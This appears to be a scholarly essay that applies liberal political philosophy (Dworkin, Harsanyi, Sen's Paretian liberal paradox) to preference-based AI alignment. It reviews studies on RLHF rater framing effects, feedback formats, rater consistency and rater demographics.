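Perfectionists have to show that a developer can identify better lives well enough to act on the difference, and that users who disagree can refuse the developer's guidance and still get the help they asked for. The claim that some lives are better than others is not enough, since many liberals privately believe it too. If Arneson is right about bad choosers, perfectionists also need a way to tell a bad choice from an unusual one, because a system given only the nun's bank balance, isolation and obedience might well classify her as needing rescue.

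## Preferences about how other people should live

A person has authority over her own life, but many of her preferences are about how other people live. A woman may want to sing in a choir and also want her neighbour to stop living with his boyfriend. A developer who adds up everyone's preferences counts both unless he decides to leave one out, and counting the second could help override the neighbour's own judgement about how to live.

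### Personal and external preferences

Dworkin took up this problem in *The DeFunis Case*, a 1976 New York Review of Books article about law school admissions. In 1945 the University of Texas had turned away a Black applicant named Sweatt because state law allowed only white students to attend. Dworkin thought it plausible that segregation satisfied more preferences in postwar Texas than integration would have, even allowing for how strongly people felt. He wanted to explain why this would not have justified segregation.

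He defines a personal preference as a preference for one's own enjoyment of some good or opportunity, and an external preference as one about what other people should get. A white applicant might have favoured segregation because it improved his own chances, because he despised Black people, or for both reasons.

Adding up preferences looks fair as long as they are about people's own lives. Dworkin imagines a town that can afford a swimming pool or a theatre but not both. Suppose 500 people want to see plays, 400 want to swim, and they all care equally. The town builds the theatre, and nobody has to decide whether drama is nobler than swimming. But if another 200 people, who never swim, want the pool because they think the theatre is immoral, the pool wins by 600 to 500, and the theatregoers lose because of what their neighbours think of them. Dworkin thinks preferences that favour other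 people distort the result too. If the 200 want the pool because they admire athletes, each swimmer benefits from his own preference and also from that of someone who likes to see him swim, which Dworkin calls a form of double counting.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that nobody's preference counts twice here, because the admirers' preferences are their own, and that ignoring them would fail to treat the admirers as equals. Dworkin answered that someone who votes for a friend's benefit has used up her vote, while someone who reports a preference about her friend's life still gets full weight for all her preferences about her own. His deeper argument was that adding up preferences appeals to people because it treats everyone as an equal, so a government that defends the practice on that ground cannot consistently give weight to a Nazi's wish that Jews should have less.

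Dworkin would therefore leave out all external preferences. When a reader pointed out that charity depends on them, Dworkin replied in The New York Review of Books that they are not bad in themselves and that nobody could be a liberal without some. He objected only to treating their popularity as a justification. If a welfare programme is fair, it is just as fair in a town where most people dislike it.

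It is often hard to tell whether a preference is personal or external. A white student's wish for white classmates sounds personal because it concerns the company he keeps, but Dworkin thinks it usually depends on contempt for Black people. He thinks no practical test could separate the two kinds of preference where prejudice is widespread. The classification can also depend on the point in dispute. Dworkin later used his argument to defend a right to read pornography in private, since other people's disgust at it is largely external. According to *Pornography* (2015), a reply that draws on feminist criticism, the argument helps to justify the ban he opposed. If pornography subordinates women, as those critics say, the wish for it may itself be partly a preference about women's place.

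### Other filters, and whether any of them is neutral

Harsanyi also excluded some preferences, but based on people's motives. In the essay that Sen and Williams (1982) reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, he leaves out preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice when adding up people's preferences, even if people would still hold them after full information and careful thought. He bases morality on general goodwill, and argues that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of spite. Harsanyi writes that the malicious person remains a member of the moral community, "but not with his whole personality".

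Harsanyi's filter removes less than Dworkin's. It keeps the kind wishes of people who admire athletes, and probably also those of a couple who want the theatre closed because they sincerely believe that plays harm the actors' souls. But it requires someone to judge motives. A tenant who wants her landlord fined for an illegal eviction may well feel resentment, and most people would think it justified. Harsanyi admits in a footnote that he has no satisfactory theory of which interests are legitimate.

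Russell told Gardels that a right to life outweighs a religious belief that requires killing, and added that this puts an upper bound on how much weight such beliefs can have. How well this protects people depends greatly on what the bound applies to. Suppose 1,000 villagers would each gain one unit of satisfaction from driving out a hermit, who would lose 500. A simple sum favours driving him out. If the developer caps each villager's hostile preference at a tenth of a unit, the villagers gain only 100 in total and the hermit stays. But in a town of 10,000, the capped preferences add up to 1,000 and he is driven out. A limit on each person's preference therefore doesn't protect an unpopular person from a large enough crowd. Russell says the right to life wins every time, which amounts to a right that no sum of preferences can outweigh.

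All of these filters depart from the plan to take people's preferences as they stand. Whether they also depart from liberal neutrality depends on whether neutrality concerns justification or effects. Dworkin's filter can pass the test of justification, because he defends it by appealing to people's equality, not by claiming that some ways of life are better than others. It fails the test of effects, because it gives full weight to what a theatregoer cares about most but not to what a missionary cares about most, which is other people's salvation.

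Dworkin's filter is harder to defend as equal treatment. Patten's state owes nothing to a view that would deprive others of self-determination, but a missionary who only hopes to persuade people threatens nobody. The filter still excludes her hope that they convert, as it would a persecutor's. Dworkin could reply that her wish to preach is personal and still counts, and that she loses only the claim that the government should provide her neighbours' conversion as a benefit to her. That seems fair to a liberal, though the missionary might answer that she never wanted the conversions for her own benefit.

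Counting external preferences, which are preferences about how other people should live, is not neutral either, because it favors ways of life that others admire over those they dislike. A developer has to either count these preferences or filter them out, and the liberal reason for filtering them out is that people are entitled to run their own lives.

### One book and two readers

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that this entitlement can conflict with even unanimous preferences. He started from the common complaint that majority rule is illiberal. It should be up to you whether you sleep on your back or your belly, even if most of the community is "nosey enough" to have a view.

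His example involves two men, whom Econlib calls Mr Prude and Mr Lewd, and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd's first choice is for Prude to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it.

Sen asks whether any rule for ranking the outcomes could meet three conditions:

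1. The rule works whatever preferences people have.
2. If everyone prefers one outcome to another, society ranks it higher. Economists call this the Pareto principle.
3. At least two people each have some pair of outcomes that they alone can rank for society. Sen calls this minimal liberalism.

Here each man decides about his own reading. Prude therefore settles the choice between reading the book himself and nobody reading it, and he puts "nobody reads" above "Prude reads". Lewd settles the choice between reading it himself and nobody reading it, and he puts "Lewd reads" above "nobody reads". Finally, both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so by the Pareto principle society must too. The ranking runs in a circle:

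Prude reads > Lewd reads > nobody reads > Prude reads

Whichever outcome society picks, it ranks another one higher.

The same thing can happen with any two people who have such rights. If both have the final say over the same pair of outcomes, it happens whenever they disagree about that pair. If their pairs share one outcome, they could have preferences like Prude's and Lewd's. If their pairs share no outcome, suppose Ann decides between x and y, and Bob between z and w. From best to worst, Ann ranks the outcomes w, x, y, z, and Bob ranks them y, z, w, x. Ann's right puts x above y, and Bob's puts z above w. Both prefer y to z and w to x, and we can suppose everyone else does too. So x beats y, y beats z, z beats w, and w beats x. The rule therefore can't work for all preferences, as it is required to.

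Adding up satisfaction never produces a circle, because the totals are just numbers. It also obeys the Pareto principle. It must therefore break the third condition, as these made-up scores show:

| | Nobody reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude's satisfaction | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Lewd's satisfaction | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Total | 10 | 14 | 6 |

Adding up the scores selects "Prude reads", even though Prude would rather nobody read the book. Changing the scores would not help as long as the two men's rankings stayed the same. "Lewd reads" could never win, because both men prefer "Prude reads", and each of the other two outcomes overrides one man's decision about his own reading. So adding up preferences does not, in general, respect people's judgement about their own lives. If a developer applied Dworkin's filter, the result would be "Lewd reads". That respects both men's decisions,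 but it has the lowest total, and both would prefer "Prude reads".

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Sen's result to reinforcement learning from human feedback. It gives each person a "protected domain", meaning pairs of outcomes on which that person's preference should prevail, and concludes that a rule meeting the first two conditions can respect at most one person's domain. This limits what a developer can guarantee for every possible set of preferences, but it doesn't show that such conflicts are common. They arise only when people care more about what others read than about what they read themselves.

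### Ways out of Sen's problem

One response is to give up the Pareto principle. Sen and Williams argue that a man's wish that a woman not read a book need not matter more than his wish not to read it himself, even if the first wish is stronger, because he may have a right only over his own reading. Some contributors to their volume would still speak of utility but change what counts toward it. James Mirrlees, a utilitarian economist, would ignore some effects on a person who could decide not to be unhappy about what someone else reads. Peter Hammond would revise utility to account for rights, and grants that the result "may bear little relation to individual preferences". A developer who aligned an AI with this revised utility could hardly claim to be taking people's preferences as they stand.

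The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people should be able to waive their rights. Karni's *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics* calls such rights alienable. If Prude insists on "nobody reads", Lewd will use his own right to read the book, the outcome Prude likes least. Prude does better by waiving his right and reading it himself. The circle then disappears, and both men prefer the result to "Lewd reads".

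This resembles the bargains that people actually make, but it means that Prude reads a book he finds indecent because he would be more upset if Lewd read it. He might reasonably say that he does not bargain over matters of conscience. *The Distribution of Rights in Society* finds neither Gibbard's proposal nor a similar one by Julian Blau completely satisfactory. It offers another way to weaken the idea of a right, but concedes that this has deficiencies too.

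Nozick thought rights should not be part of a social ranking. People exercise their rights first, and society chooses only among the outcomes that remain. Prude doesn't read the book, Lewd does, and society has nothing left to decide. Ungureanu argues that this solution is inconsistent with Nozick's own theory of natural rights. But it fits how most liberals think about reading, and it leaves the two men free to make a deal. Enforcing that deal would require someone to check what Lewd reads at home, and a liberal might object to that more than to the original problem.

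### What raters have preferences about

*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) describes the usual set-up, in which people give preferences over options and developers use these to determine a model's behaviour globally. A rater rarely receives the help she is judging. Suppose a bride asks a chatbot to write wedding vows in which she promises to obey her husband. One answer contains well-written vows, and the other suggests that she consider something more equal. If most raters, who will not have to say the vows themselves, prefer the second, the chatbot learns to give that kind of answer to the next bride who asks.

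In Dworkin's terms, these ratings are largely external preferences. Some raters may disapprove of wives who obey. Others may pick the answer they would want at their own weddings, a personal preference that becomes external when the developer applies it to other people's weddings. The record of the comparison looks the same in both cases, so nobody can filter out the external preferences afterwards.

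Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would object to calling raters' judgments preferences. They point out that raters typically judge how well an answer meets a standard such as helpfulness or harmlessness, and do not report what they would want as users. On this view, a rater is more like an examiner than someone interfering in other people's lives. This is a good defence of ratings about spelling or arithmetic, but it works less well for the vows, because a rater deciding which answer is more helpful to the bride will probably draw on their own idea of a good marriage.

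A developer could instead ask users what they themselves would enjoy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a case in which most users say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories. These answers are reasonable evidence of what the users would enjoy, but they do not settle whether the model should produce the stories. For the vows, the developer could ask the bride herself, or collect users' ratings of their own conversations. But if the developer pools those ratings to train one model, each user's taste again helps decide what other people get.

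### One model for everyone, or one for each user

Pooling preferences is sometimes fair. Dworkin does not object when the swimmers outvote the theatregoers on personal preferences, because the town can afford only one building. A chatbot developer rarely faces that constraint, because it can give the same model a record of each user's instructions and past choices, so that one bride gets traditional vows and another gets equal ones. If the developer could easily have satisfied both brides but satisfies only one, it owes the other a better justification than that more people disagreed with her.

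The argument from respect is therefore much stronger for a personalised model than for a shared one. A model that follows the bride's preferences about her own vows lets her decide, whereas one that follows raters' pooled choices lets other people decide, so its developer can't defend it as deferring to people's judgement about their own lives. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a reward model trained on pooled labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors optimises an implicit aggregation rule rather than society's preferences. Even if the contractors were representative, they would still be judging the bride's vows for her. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) examines what causes individual participants' losses from this kind of training, which is closer to the bride's complaint than average satisfaction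 would be.

A shared model can still be respectful if raters reward answers that do what the user asked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat learning how to assist people as a separate task from learning what each user prefers, so one model could learn how to assist from raters and learn each user's preferences from that user. Many raters presumably think that a bride should have the vows she wants. But that is also an external preference, though a liberal one, and her freedom would depend on its staying popular. If the developer thinks she is entitled to decide, it should instruct raters to reward answers that follow her decision, rather than rely on them to agree.

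Personalised models would also settle the case of Prude and Lewd as Nozick suggests. Lewd's assistant would find him the novel, Prude's would not offer it, and neither man's preference about what the other reads would count. They would miss the outcome they both prefer unless they arranged it between themselves.

### Where personalisation runs out

Many requests affect someone who is not in the conversation. A landlord may want an assistant to rank applicants for a flat with members of his own church first. Like Dworkin's white student, he might call this a personal preference about whom he deals with. If the assistant complies, other applicants lose a home because of his view of them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a good assistant respects the preferences and values of others, and might refuse a direct request to harm them. For the copyrighted stories, they suggest that copyright holders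 could veto what most users want. Neither rule can come from the user's own preferences, so the developer or the law must supply both and apply them to every user's model.

Someone also has to set a personalised model's starting point, because the model has little data about a new user and must rely on what it has learned from everyone else. Suppose a developer estimates a user's taste by averaging her own choices with the general pattern, and gives the general pattern as much weight as 20 of her choices. After five choices, her own make up only 20% of the estimate, and they don't reach 90% until she has made 180. A user with common tastes hardly notices, because the general pattern already suits her, but a nun would notice the mismatch for months and might give up on the assistant long before it had learned to help her.

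The developer could shorten the wait by asking new users what they want, but it would have to choose the questions. It also has to decide which parts of the model users can change. If a setting for religious observance offers "none", "some" and "strict", the nun can pick "strict" but may not get what she wants, because whoever wrote the options was thinking about diet.

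## How the question shapes the preference

Edelman and colleagues argue in a footnote that deciding which preferences to ask about already takes a theory of value. A person could compare endlessly many pairs of outcomes, and developers can ask her about only a few. To find out whether she values integrity, they would have to ask about particular trade-offs, such as telling the truth when a lie would be kinder, or keeping a promise under pressure. They would think of those questions only if they already had an idea of what integrity is. On this argument, developers who are good at eliciting preferences rely on their own views about what is worth caring about, and should admit it.

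If that is right, a developer who collects preferences still has to take a view of the good. Asking raters questions may also help create the judgements that developers are trying to discover. If a rater has no view until someone asks, a developer who defers to her answer is partly deferring to whoever wrote the question.

### Letting users choose the questions

A defender of preferences can reply that developers can sample questions from real use instead of choosing them. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website that works this way. Users type whatever they like, read answers from two unnamed models side by side, and vote for one, so the government does not have to decide which topics they should ask about. The site suggests some prompts, but people use these for less than 6% of queries.

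This largely answers the footnote as written, but the developer still has to decide how much weight to give each subject. If one conversation in 10,000 is about whether to stop treating a dying parent, a random sample of 50,000 comparisons would include about five on that subject. The developer can collect more if it thinks the subject matters more than its frequency suggests. Otherwise, it can accept that the model's answers on the subject will depend mostly on what people liked in emails and recipes.

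*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 7,978 conversations from PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers from late 2023. Participants picked the subject freely in 3,103 of these conversations, and in the rest PRISM's designers asked them to talk about their values or a controversial topic. After each conversation, participants said how much various qualities had mattered in choosing their favourite answer. In the unguided conversations, 21% of responses to the item about values were "not applicable". So people's values come up much of the time in real use, but a developer who wants to learn about them efficiently has a reason to ask about them.

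The footnote therefore establishes less than its authors want. A developer must decide how much each subject counts, but it can do so without a theory of what values are. "Count every conversation equally" is a crude rule, yet devout and secular users could both accept it. (Users also have no say over which answers they get to compare, and that choice can change the winner.)

### Scoring answers and ranking them

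The developer also has to choose a format for the feedback. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected two kinds of feedback on answers from Alpaca, a small early chatbot. In one format, people scored each answer separately from 1 to 7. In the other, they picked the better of two answers or called them equal. The researchers then checked whether the answer with the higher score was also the one people picked. Across 500 comparisons, the two formats gave the same result only 40.6% of the time.

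Most of the mismatches involved ties. In about 45% of comparisons, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The formats picked opposite winners in only 14%. People also often disagree with each other when the format stays the same. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's rankings with the majority view of three others and found 62.7% agreement, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. By the same rule, the scores and the rankings agree about 63% of the time, so changing the format seems to have caused roughly as much disagreement as changing the person.

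They also found that the format of the test affected which training method looked better, and this result is harder to attribute to noise. They trained one reward model on scores and another on rankings, using feedback from an AI rater, and had each pick the best of 64 answers to a question. People then compared the chosen answers with those of a rival chatbot. When people judged by ranking, answers picked at random beat the rival 33.9% of the time, those picked by the score-trained model 39.2%, and those picked by the ranking-trained model 45.1%. When people judged by scoring, the ranking-trained model lost its advantage, improving on random picking by 4.3 percentage points, compared with 5 for the score-trained model.

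Formats also differ in whether they let people say they have no preference. Bansal and colleagues had to drop every tie before training on rankings, because the standard method can't learn from ties. The AI rater had called 47% of its pairs equal. A form with only two buttons doesn't record ties. Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, compared six interfaces with 360 people who judged text summaries and image colours. They recommend that people rank several options at once and show how far apart they are. All six interfaces had an "I don't know" button. A liberal should want this button, because without it the developer will record a preference for someone who has none.

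### Rewording the question and training the rater

Survey researchers have known for decades that the wording of a question affects the answers. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) gives the example that people answer differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television than when asked whether it should "allow" them. It also cites an experiment in which people labelled tweets. They found offensive language in 40.0% of the tweets with one arrangement of the questions and in 33.8% with another.

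With opinions about tweets, nobody can tell which arrangement came closer to what people really thought. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using a simple computer game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. Everyone learned these rules, so the researchers knew what the participants were trying to achieve. Participants then watched pairs of short clips and said which path they preferred.

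One sensible way to compare such clips is to add up the points the vehicle earned, and another is to measure how far its moves fell short of the best possible play. A vehicle that wanders off to collect a few coins might win on the first measure but lose on the second. The researchers tried three ways to push people towards one or the other.

- They displayed the relevant number next to each clip, without telling people to use it. With about 40 people in each group, this moved preferences significantly towards whichever number they displayed.
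- They taught people to calculate one of the numbers and to judge by it. With ten people in each group, this worked for both numbers. When participants moved on to a different game, only the training in adding up points still had a significant effect on their choices.
- They changed the question. One group read "Which path do you prefer?", another "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and a third "Which path reflects better decision-making?" With nine people in each group, the effect was small, and it was significant only for the question about outcomes.

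In a version of the game that involved chance, neither rewording had a significant effect in the intended direction. But one of them, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", moved people significantly towards a standard the researchers had not intended.

The groups were tiny and were playing a game, so the wording result is weak evidence of how much rewording a question would change ratings of chatbot answers. The results on displayed numbers and training are stronger, and probably more relevant, since companies give their raters instructions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues openly recommend such influence. They say it makes the data fit the algorithm's assumptions by changing only how people express their goals, not the goals themselves. That is easy to believe in a game with a known score. But there is no known score for wedding vows, so a developer who trains raters to judge them in a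 certain way can't check that the training has left the raters' views of marriage unchanged.

The two standards in the game also resemble an old disagreement in ethics. The researchers point out that winning a lottery is better than losing, even though buying the ticket was a bad decision. Suppose a user asks whether she was right to keep a promise that left her much worse off. Raters whose instructions mention outcomes may well prefer a different answer from raters whose instructions mention good conduct.

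### The same choice, ten times

If people already hold the judgements that developers collect, they should mostly give the same answer when asked again. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by asking participants which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Participants could do ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 choices in each. Six choices came up repeatedly, with the patients and their details in a different order. In one, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependant and had waited five years. The second would gain 20 years, had no dependants and had waited three. They also differed in weight and how much they would be able to work. Choices between these two patients split 53 to 47.

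In the larger of the two studies, 52 people answered enough questions for analysis. Participants gave their own usual answer more than 99% of the time on the three choices where almost everyone agreed, and between 86% and 88% of the time on the three controversial ones. Only five people never changed their answer to any of the six.

People do not seem to have changed their answers out of haste, because they took longer over the answers that departed from their usual one. They changed their answers most often when their other choices suggested that they saw the two patients as nearly equal. A defender of preferences can accept this, since it roughly matches the Bradley-Terry formula. Under that formula, someone who picks one patient 87% of the time scores that patient about 1.9 points higher than the other.

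The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model to each session and used it to predict a choice for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person made the same prediction for about 80% of the pairs. For an imaginary participant who followed one fixed rule, the figure was 89%, so the small amount of data in each session accounts for about half of the mismatch. Wavering over close calls might account for some of the rest, but some people were probably also changing how they weighed the patients. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which followed 404 people through at least three sessions, found that a person's models differed more when the sessions were further apart, which random wavering would not cause.

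The participants in these studies at least seem to have had views about kidneys, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many ratings don't reflect any view. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly random answers when researchers repeated a political question months later, and concluded that they had no opinion to measure. Ghafouri and colleagues found something similar in PRISM, where one participant saw the same friendly reply to "Hello" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. They call this lack of an opinion a non-attitude, and distinguish it from a constructed preference, which a person forms on the spot from whatever comes to mind. For example, another participant scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed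 balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

A liberal can respect a constructed preference. A woman who has never thought about giving her brother a kidney may make up her mind when the doctor asks her, and the decision is still hers as long as it isn't determined by the form. Raters' choices are different because a developer collects them as evidence of what people think, and a choice with no view behind it doesn't provide that evidence.

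### What more data can fix

Inconsistency in ratings matters when it favours one answer over another. Suppose 55% of raters favour answer A, and everyone presses the wrong button 10% of the time. On average, A's share falls to 54%. With 1,000 raters, chance will typically move the result by a point or two, and with 100,000 by a fraction of a point, so A will almost certainly win. Now suppose nobody makes mistakes, but the wording moves eight raters in every 100 from A to B. A's share falls to 47%, and collecting more ratings only makes the developer more confident that B is the better answer. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) likewise distinguishes random noise, which aggregation can deal with, from the structured errors that framing produces, which aggregation doesn't remove.

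Developers can keep some kinds of framing from favoring one model over another. *Copilot Arena* (2025) presents a tool that shows programmers two code suggestions from different models, one above the other. The tool shuffles their order so that a habit of choosing the top one helps both models equally. It also waits until both suggestions are ready before showing them, so that the faster model has no advantage.

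The precaution is at least as important when AI models do the rating. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examines 27 sets of AI choices between two texts. The order of the texts decided 40% of the choices in the median set and 84% in the worst. Bansal and colleagues had their AI rater compare each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if its pick changed.

A developer can balance the order of two answers by using each order half the time, but can't do the same for wording, because nobody has a complete list of the ways to ask a question. If a developer averages over ten wordings, and seven mention outcomes while three mention duties, the average will lean towards outcomes.

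Noise can do harm too if it affects one side more than the other. Suppose 45% of raters favour A and always choose it, while 55% favour B but press the wrong button 30% of the time. A then wins with about 61% of the vote, although most raters prefer B. Ghafouri and colleagues found a similar imbalance in ratings of how harmful various requests were. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher, out of 100, than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of the requests.

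Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing such raters would produce a better model. A consistent rater is not necessarily right. She may just be applying a simpler rule, such as marking anything that sounds dangerous as harmful. Removing the others would make the chatbot stricter, and the developer would have to defend that as a decision about what the chatbot should refuse.

### Which neutrality is at risk

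Framing need not violate neutrality of aim, because a developer who picks a wording for being short and clear is not trying to promote a way of life. It need not violate neutrality of justification either, at least until the developer learns that two wordings produce different winners. The developer then needs a reason for choosing between them, and brevity is a poor reason for deciding how millions of people will get advice about marriage or God. Framing may well breach neutrality of effects, as does almost everything else a developer does.

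The wording of the question mainly threatens neutrality of treatment. Suppose a company asks raters which answer would leave the user happier. A rater who thinks happiness is what makes a life good can answer directly. A rater who thinks a nun should keep her vow, whether or not it makes her happy, must either answer a question she considers irrelevant or ignore her instructions. Each rater has one vote, but the question suits one outlook better than the other. Asking "Which answer is better?" would be fairer because raters would apply their own standards, but it would be harder to know what their choices meant.

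### Interviews about values

People who prefer structured values can't avoid the problem by asking for reasons. In the moral graph study, a language model chose the follow-up questions and wrote the card that each participant approved. Wu's main experiment gives reason for caution about this kind of approval. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers and explained some of their choices. Four times per person, the page asking for an explanation secretly swapped in the answer they had rejected and labeled it as their choice. Participants did not object in 91% of these cases. One had chosen a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When she was then shown the other answer, which calls Lucifer a planet, she praised it as specific and accurate.

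These people had little at stake. Wu notes that in earlier experiments on moral attitudes, participants noticed between a third and a half of the swaps. In a questionnaire afterwards, 40% of Wu's own participants showed some awareness that something had been wrong. Still, the trick affected their explanations and not the choices they had already made. An ordinary preference record would have kept the original choice, whereas an interviewer who writes up people's reasons relies on their explanations. A participant who approves a card may recognise her own view in it, or may accept a plausible account of herself. To tell which, researchers could have two differently instructed models interview the same person, a few weeks apart, and see whether the cards match.

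The same doubt applies to some evidence on the other side. *PRISM-X* (2026) resurveyed 530 PRISM participants after about 22 months and showed them what they had written about how an AI should behave, and 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences. This would be stronger evidence if they had written much the same thing again without seeing their earlier answers.

### Testing whether a preference holds

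Ghafouri and colleagues propose checking whether people's answers stay the same over time, under different wordings and in different orders. A developer could combine these checks by showing the same people the same pairs of AI responses twice, two weeks apart. Half would get the same format both times, and half would switch, from scoring to ranking or from one wording to another. If 87% of the first group and 85% of the second repeat their choices, the format hardly matters, and the developer can reasonably say it found preferences people already had. If only 65% of the second group repeat theirs, and most of the changes go in the same direction, the format is producing much of the result. The developer should also compare religious and secular raters, because a wording that changes only one group's choices is a bigger problem for neutrality than one that affects both equally.

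Some preferences pass a version of this test. Chen and colleagues found that people who asked for shorter answers in their written comments also gave less weight to length when they scored answers, even if they had made the request in an earlier conversation. General priorities did less well on the test. People who said that a quality such as factual accuracy mattered to them gave higher scores to models that other participants considered strong on that quality, but not to answers whose text did better on the researchers' measures of it. It would be useful to know whether preferences about abortion or obedience are more like the preference for short answers or these general priorities.

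Raters could pass the test and still understand the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. A developer would therefore also have to ask raters what they thought the word meant.

If a preference fails the test, the developer could record that raters had no settled view and train the model to ask each user what kind of answer she wants. The developer would then need to test the wording of that question too.

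## Whose preferences are collected

Developers usually collect preferences from paid raters, from users who press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, or from members of the public who accept an invitation to join a study. Each of these groups leaves out some of the people the model affects, even if the developer words every question fairly.

### Raters, users and invited samples

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rate answers for InstructGPT, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). It chose people who did well on a screening test, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. The instructions also covered cases where OpenAI's criteria conflicted, as when a user asks for something harmful. OpenAI asked raters to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness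 first in the final evaluations. A rater following these instructions could therefore pick opposite answers to the same request at the two stages, even if her own views stayed the same.

These raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, who produced none of the training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. But people who follow the same instructions should agree more than people who apply their own standards, so these figures are little evidence of whether the public would agree.

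Paid rating has since become an industry. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes annotators who work inside managed production systems, often as crowdworkers or contractors. It argues that their working conditions could systematically distort their choices, but presents this as a plausible hypothesis to test.

A developer can also use guidelines to protect users, for example by having raters reward the wedding vows a bride asked for. But then it can't claim to be simply following people's preferences.

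The choice of raters matters as well as their instructions. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI paper, says that raters should include members of the groups a model will affect. It also reports a voluntary survey of 21 of the project's raters, who were more likely to be White and American. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) points out that the InstructGPT raters were mostly young, White or Southeast Asian, and college-educated, and that almost none were 65 or over.

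Users who rate an answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down at least asked the question themselves, so they know what they wanted from the answer. But these ratings leave out people who don't use the product, people who tried it and left, and the many users who never rate anything. Suppose 100,000 people read an answer about prayer, which pleases 80% of them and offends the rest. If 1% of the pleased and 8% of the offended rate it, the developer receives 800 thumbs up and 1,600 thumbs down, and may drop an answer that most readers liked.

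Invited samples let a developer target a particular population, including people who have never used a chatbot. These samples still miss anyone who doesn't join survey panels or can't read the study's language. Like paid raters, the participants often judge help that somebody else will receive.

### How much the choice of people matters

The PRISM dataset shows that changing the participants can change which model scores highest. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples matched to the census in the UK and the US. Participants wrote their own prompts, saw answers from up to four of 21 models, and scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers deliberately gave them no guidelines on what makes an answer good.

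Compared with the ranking for the whole pool, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the US, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven places in Africa. Some of this is probably chance, since the researchers could hardly separate the top ten models when they drew 100 people at random from the whole pool. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), which uses PRISM's sample, reports that its African participants all came from one country, so the result for Africa reflects only that country.

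Kirk and colleagues then simulated what happens when a small group chooses for everyone. They drew 100 people from the representative American sample, found the model those people rated highest, and calculated how well it would suit the whole sample. They repeated this many times, and did the same with groups of only men, only white people or only people aged 45 and over. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a worse model, and letting only men choose tended to leave the population less satisfied.

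When only white people chose, the population as a whole seemed to do slightly better than when a representative group of the same size chose, but non-white people did worse. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would see no problem. Even the most popular model was Americans' first choice only 45% of the time when they saw it beside up to three others.

Participants in the US asked about abortion more often than those in any other region. If a developer collects preferences from conversations like these, Americans will supply a disproportionate share of the evidence about how a chatbot should discuss abortion with people in other countries.

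### From raters' views to a model's behaviour

Santurkar and colleagues provided the best-known early evidence that preference training shifts a model towards some groups' opinions. They asked nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys, and compared the models' answers with those of 60 groups of Americans. A score of 1 meant that the spread of answers was identical. OpenAI's davinci, which had no feedback training, scored 0.773 with conservatives and 0.774 with liberals. Text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback, matched both groups less well, especially conservatives, scoring 0.683 with them and 0.721 with liberals. It also matched people on high incomes better than people on low incomes, while davinci better matched people on low incomes.

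This fits the profile of the InstructGPT raters, but Santurkar and colleagues warn that they cannot infer who trained OpenAI's commercial models, because the company has not published those data. The choice of raters also can't be the whole explanation, because every model, including those not trained on feedback, was a poor match for people over 65, widowed people and frequent worshippers.

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) later found a different skew by having seven open reward models score the possible answers to 493 Pew questions. The scores best matched the opinions of people from the American South with less formal education. They also matched the opinions of people with incomes under $30,000 better than those of some religious groups and of people with more extreme politics. So preference training does not always favour the educated and well-off. But the seven models ranked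 the groups fairly similarly, with an average correlation of 0.67, where 1 would mean identical rankings, so a group whose opinions matched one model's scores poorly would probably match most of the others poorly too.

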